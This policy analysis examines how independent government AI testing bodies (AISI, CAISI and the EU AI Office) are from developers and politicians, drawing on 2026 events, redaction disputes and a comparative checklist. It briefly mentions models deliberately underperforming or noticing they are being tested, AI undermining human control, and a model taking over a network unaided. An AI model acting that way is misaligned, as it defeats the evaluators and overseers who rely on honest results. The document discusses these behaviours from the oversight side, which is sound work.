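| Fear of losing access | AISI lost early access in September 2026, apparently at the White House's request. | AISI or CAISI softened a finding to keep access. |
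| Hope of later jobs | The chair of ARIA took a job at Anthropic. | A tester went easy on a future employer. |
| Shared outlook | Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. | AISI neglects harms that developers consider unimportant. |
| Funding | Taxpayers pay for both bodies, and Amazon gives computing credits to AISI's Alignment Project. | The credits affected which research AISI funded. |

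Companies sometimes influence regulators openly. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended ways for outsiders to test frontier models, which the company hoped would inform emerging standards. OpenAI knows a lot about the subject, so evaluators should take its advice seriously, but they could also consider how each recommendation would affect the result. Giving a model better tools tends to raise the measured danger, so evaluators have more reason to trust that advice because it goes against the company's interest in looking safe. They should get a second opinion if the company recommends leaving out a type of test.

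### The withdrawal test

An evaluator can measure its dependence on a developer without determining anyone's motives by asking, for each thing the developer supplies, what it could still conclude without it. Losing access is a realistic possibility. In the week of 9 July 2026, researchers told MPs not to count on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) says raised fears that only Washington would get to review such models.

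| If the developer withdrew | The evaluator could still conclude | It could no longer conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | How well released and open-weight models do, and roughly where the trend is heading | Whether this model is safe to release |
| The reduced-safeguard version | How well the safeguards hold, and what the model does once testers get past them | That the model lacks a dangerous ability |
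| Raw chain of thought | What the model did | Whether it noticed the test or failed on purpose |
| Training records and internal tests | Whether the model can solve newly written tasks | Whether it memorised old ones, or did better in the developer's hands |
| Help from engineers | Anything that its own logs and repeated runs establish | Whether an odd result came from a fault in the developer's service |
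| Computing credits | Whatever it can afford to test with public money | Results that need very long or very numerous runs |
| The hosted model it uses to mark answers | Anything that people or an open-weight model can mark | Whether new marks are comparable with old ones |

Some findings depend on the developer more than others. If OpenAI cut off access tomorrow, AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can complete its hardest cyber range would still hold, as long as AISI had kept its logs. A finding that the model could not help with a biological weapon would be much less reliable, because it would rest on the developer's word that the safeguards were off and that nobody had got better results, and AISI could not go back and check.

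September's interruption was an unplanned test of how much AISI could do without special access from the companies. AISI could still publish its Astra simulations. Once Claude Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models went on sale, it could test them through customer accounts, but it could not warn anyone about them before their launch. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so AISI had no customer account for it and could conclude almost nothing about it firsthand.

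A body can pass the test and still be biased. The Office of Thrift Supervision would have done well on it, since it could demand a bank's records without the bank's consent, yet it failed to act on 500 deficiencies. The test detects dependence on information, access and resources, but not an official's hopes for a job or a team's shared assumptions.

In an afternoon, a testing team can check how far its most recent report depends on the developer. It lists the main conclusions, writes the inputs that came from the developer beside each one, and crosses out one input at a time to see which conclusions are still supported. Suppose the report on Model X reaches ten conclusions. Without help from the developer's engineers, nine are still supported. Without the reduced-safeguard version of the model, only four are, and the six that lose support include the statement that Model X cannot take over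 a company's network unaided. The team then knows which promise from the developer it most needs in writing, and which statement a minister should not rely on without asking where the evidence came from.

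## Rules that protect independence

A government evaluator needs independence from both the companies whose models it tests and the ministers or presidents who control its budget. A rule that protects it from one group can make it more dependent on the other. If a government replaces a developer's money with a public grant, the developer can no longer use funding to influence the evaluator, but a minister who dislikes a finding can cut the grant.

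Legal power over developers carries a similar risk. A law that let a minister demand any model at any time would stop developers from choosing what testers see, but the minister could use it against a company that had criticised the government and leave its competitors alone. The American government's quarrel with Anthropic suggests this could happen. Moving the testers into a private non-profit would protect them from ministers, but they would still need developers' permission to test models.

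In 2024 a House of Lords committee asked for stronger governance and transparency at AISI and its parent department to guard against regulatory capture, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Including the department was sensible, because a company that cannot influence the testers may still influence the people who set their budget. The best-documented case of an evaluator losing control of its own work occurred in the United States two years later, and the pressure came from politicians rather than companies.

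### How CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays an account sourced to several people familiar with the matter. It appeared eight days after the president signed Executive Order 14409. The halt did not cover the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published in July. In August Congress began asking why the other reports had stopped. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, according to the story carried by ABC News.

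The administration has also kept its framework for testing frontier models secret. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it on 10 September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that by then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents. The two sides reached an agreement that month. In early November, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The same White House office had asked developers to hold new models back from AISI.

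Some of this secrecy has a reasonable security rationale. Developers could train models on published tests, or aim just below a published threshold. A detailed report on an American model might also help a hostile state identify which model was worth stealing. These are reasons to withhold tasks, thresholds and some results, but they give the government much less reason to hide its procedure, such as how long a review takes or whether a company can challenge the outcome. AISI's report on the Astra models also shows that an evaluator can publish an alarming result in time for defenders to act on it, without giving attackers instructions.

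The Associated Press's account of CAISI staff reporting informally to the White House is credible but thinly sourced. It relies on two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in institutions like CAISI.

Being closer to the president could also help the centre. Direct access to the White House might have given CAISI's evaluations more influence on the decision to block Anthropic's models in June. Supporters of the change hope it would bring the centre more money too, although Congress sets the budget and the president can only ask for an increase.

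Britain also moved AISI closer to the prime minister in 2026, which seems to have given the institute more influence. On 29 November AISI wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But the decision was his, and a prime minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private.

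CAISI's informal arrangement is worse in one respect, because a White House aide could ask for a change by telephone and might leave no record for Congress to find. A formal reporting line with written instructions would make interference easier to trace and keep most of the benefits of closeness.

### Access and the choice of tests

A legal right to access stops a developer from refusing whenever it likes, though it might not have overcome the White House's request in September 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of such a right second among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework.

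The main drawback is that developers might supply only what the law requires and stop offering the engineers, unpublished tools and early warnings that have improved AISI's tests. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping the voluntary agreements and reserving the legal power for cases where they fail. To prevent political abuse, it could give the power to the testing body instead of a minister, require the same published criteria for every developer, and let companies appeal to a court. Appeals take time, so Parliament would also have to specify in the law whether testing could begin during an appeal.

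An evaluator also needs control over what it tests. Otherwise a developer could steer it towards risks the company has already dealt with, or a minister could tell it to leave out a politically awkward subject. When British ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government may reasonably decide which risks deserve public money, and people could object to this choice because ministers had made it openly, whereas they could not object to a private instruction to drop one test of one model if they never knew about it.

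A good rule would therefore let ministers set broad priorities in a published document and leave individual tests to the institute's scientists. However, the scientists may spend months on a risk that interests them more than it worries the public. An annual review by a parliamentary committee would let ministers and MPs challenge that choice without interfering in a test under way.

### Who decides what the public can read

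On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

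The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure might prevent leaks, but observers would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. A ban on working at two companies at once would do little harm if it covered only individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and compare them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a second-hand account of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information.

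A company can influence a report through a veto that it never uses. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. It says that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the company's feedback led to minor changes but altered none of the conclusions. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known that it existed. Readers of a favourable review therefore need to know whether the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. METR expected its later work with Anthropic to be on different terms.

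Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

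Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because if competitors learned from a report how to speed up their research, that could increase the danger the evaluators were assessing. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who read it might have reached a different conclusion.

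METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully examine the evidence behind this disagreement.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, argues that a verdict alone is a poor substitute for the evidence. Cotra's reasons are that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. By contrast, people can trust a short verdict from a car crash test because engineers agree on how to run one.

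A public evaluator could give a developer a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to point out errors and ask for redactions. The evaluator would then decide which changes to make, and an independent official or a court would settle disputes. For each redaction, the evaluator would state the reason, which conclusions depend on the missing material, and when it expects to publish that material. In a report on Model X, the evaluator might explain that it is withholding one way of getting past the safeguards until the developer has fixed the fault, and that the conclusion about misuse by customers depends on the withheld material.

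However, a developer that cannot block a report may share less information, especially where no law requires it to share any. Explaining a redaction can also reveal the secret, which is why METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe. One remedy is to redact only the public version and send the full report to officials with security clearance and a small parliamentary committee. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its outside evaluators, who can see confidential information and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

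Reports also need protection from ministers, which rules against a company veto do not provide. Ministers could see figures from Britain's Office for National Statistics up to 24 hours before everyone else until the office ended the practice in July 2017. AI evaluators could not copy this precedent exactly, because the government may need several days to warn hospitals or banks about a new danger. But a law could let ministers read a report early without letting them change it, and require them to give a public reason for any delay.

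### Money, jobs and private interests

A budget fixed for several years makes it harder for politicians to punish an evaluator for one unwelcome report. CAISI, with an annual budget and a temporary loan, had no such protection. But with stable funding, a government can't easily move the money when priorities change, or shrink a body that does poor work. A three-year budget with a published review in the final year would be a reasonable compromise, though a future legislature could still reverse it.

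Limits on later employment reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible employer. A 2004 American law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they have recently examined until a year after they leave the government. The obvious equivalent for AI would bar testers from joining any developer whose model they had tested in the previous year. But there are so few frontier developers that many testers would be barred from almost all of them.

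The waiting period would make recruitment harder, because people who had already accepted a pay cut to join the government would also lose a year of industry pay when they left. A government could pay them during that time. In the illustrative team of 26 testers, 13 leave each year, so at IFP's rate of $350,000 per person this would cost up to about $4.6 million a year, nearly half of CAISI's annual budget. A cheaper rule would require staff to report any job talks with a company at once and stop working on its models, but this would not cover an official who is only hoping for an offer.

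Disclosing interests lets others judge whether someone should work on a particular test. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. That may be too narrow for a government tester, since a person with OpenAI shares could also gain from a damaging report on Anthropic. But former employees may find shares in a private company hard to sell, so a strict ban on holding shares would exclude some of the people with the most relevant experience.

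Recusing someone from a decision works better for a junior tester than for a director. After the chair of ARIA accepted a post at Anthropic, the science committee asked ministers, in a letter published by the House of Commons, whether some conflicts are too significant for recusal to solve. A job or large shareholding at a major developer would probably be such a conflict for the head of an AI testing body. A director who had to leave the room whenever staff discussed Anthropic or OpenAI would miss much of the institute's most important work.

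Politicians can also use conflicts of interest as an excuse to remove people they distrust, as may have happened to Collin Burns at CAISI. To prevent this, a government could publish its rules on past employment before it advertises a job, apply them equally to former staff of every developer, and appoint the director for a fixed term. The government would then have to give a reason for dismissing the director, though this would also make a poor director harder to remove.

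### Reporting the models that testers did not get

A public evaluator should also have a duty to report when it cannot test an important model. Otherwise, the public may assume that the evaluator has tested everything. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access despite their promises at the 2023 summit. Two years later, the public still had to learn from newspapers that AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release.

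The evaluator could publish an entry for each major model on the day it launches, which would avoid revealing a secret product. The entry would state whether the evaluator had asked for the model, when it got access and for how long, which version it received, and who refused if it got nothing. Publishing only the percentage of models received would be a poor substitute, since an evaluator that received 18 of 20 could accurately report 90% access even if the missing two were the most dangerous.

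The drawback is that a developer might respond to public embarrassment by cooperating less. Ministers might also want to keep quiet about a refusal caused by an ally. An accurate entry for the models that AISI did not get in September 2026 might have had to name the White House as well as the companies. The law should therefore place the duty on the evaluator, so that a minister could not quietly waive it. The duty would still not get AISI any of the missing models.

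Testers also need a safe way to object if someone tells them to leave a refusal or a finding out of a report. The Commons committee lists weak whistleblower protection as its tenth gap. Any new protection should cover government testers as well as developers' employees, because the Associated Press's sources feared repercussions for people still at CAISI.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

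A body that both tests models and enforces the law can act quickly on what it finds. It needs only one team of experts, who are scarce, and companies can't ignore it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (12 October 2026), Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan used this history to argue for expert institutions such as AISI. But the factory inspectors could enter mills and enforce the law, and AISI has no such powers over developers.

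There are good reasons to keep testing and regulation separate. Developers may speak more frankly to a tester that cannot fine them, and a regulator that has allowed a model's release has a reason to defend that decision when new evidence appears. The United States dealt with a similar problem in air safety in 1974, when Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation. The board can criticise the aviation regulator but can't set rules. The department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days.

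A 90-day limit for replies would be too slow for frontier AI. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, about one launch every 55 days, a reply could arrive after the company had replaced the model. Separate bodies might also duplicate work, and each could assume the other was handling a warning. A short deadline, perhaps ten working days for a serious finding, would reduce the delay and the confusion.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but no British regulator has clear responsibility for them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body co-ordinates their work. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the government wanted the vast majority of AI systems regulated at the point of use. That may work for an AI system that reads X-rays, which a health regulator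 can supervise, but it works less well for a model's general hacking ability, which criminals could use against any industry. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

In its report of 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified gaps across the whole system. Besides access, these include independent verification of developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, and the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants targeted regulation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation on which AISI has relied, and says that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what level of risk is acceptable.

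A regulator separate from AISI, which the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed in July, would fit these aims best. If AISI enforced the new duty and imposed the fines itself, it would find it harder to preserve voluntary cooperation. The regulator would still need enough technical staff to understand AISI's findings. It should also be able to order a test that AISI has not chosen to run, and AISI should be free to publish any objection.

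The government appears not to have published a formal reply to the committee by early December. Its closest response came on 30 November, when Burnham gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' work, and the use of AI for good. He said independent experts might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether developers would accept such principles, given Anthropic's recent redactions. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly with leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

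Independent verification could range from a report that a company can redact to an inspection backed by law. Narayan had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". To judge whether a new bill meets Burnham's third principle, MPs could start by asking who chooses the experts, who can refuse them access, and who approves their reports.

The European Union has put both testing and enforcement inside the Commission. This lets the AI Office move directly from a worrying test result to an order or a fine, but the Commission could be reluctant to publish evidence that its earlier judgement was wrong. Outside experts can help if the Office lets them publish any disagreement.

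### A checklist for judging a public body

The questions below concern the position in early December 2026. "Unknown" is neither a pass nor a fail.

| Question | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand a model by law? | No, though a bill before Parliament may change this | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Does it choose its own tests? | Mostly, within priorities that ministers set | Partly, but the NSA decides which models cross the hacking threshold | Yes, after consulting member states' representatives |
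| Can a company block its reports? | Unknown, but it has published criticism of developers | Unknown | No general veto, but the Commission must protect trade secrets |
| Can politicians block its reports? | Probably, since it is part of the Cabinet Office | Yes, and they reportedly have | Probably, since it is part of the Commission |
| Does it explain each redaction? | Unknown | Unknown, and nobody has publicly explained the wider halt | Unknown |
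| Is its funding secure? | Fairly large, but open to cuts | No | Partly, with new posts dependent on the 2027 budget |
| Do rules limit staff's later jobs? | Yes, general civil service rules, but any extra rules for testers are unknown | Yes, general federal rules, but any extra rules for testers are unknown | Yes, EU staff rules, but any extra rules for testers are unknown |
| Does it publish testers' financial interests? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
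| Does it regularly list models it could not test? | No | No | Unknown |
| Who can act on a dangerous result? | Ministers and other public bodies, with limited powers over developers | Other federal agencies | The Commission |

A simple count of good answers would be misleading. The AI Office does best on legal access but has little public record of testing. AISI has a good record of publishing awkward findings but little legal protection if a future minister wants to stop it from publishing them. A larger budget would let CAISI run more tests, but the public would learn little from them unless the centre could publish again.

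Some of the unknown entries would be easy to fill. Each body could publish its rules on redactions, later jobs and financial interests on a single web page without revealing any tests or trade secrets.
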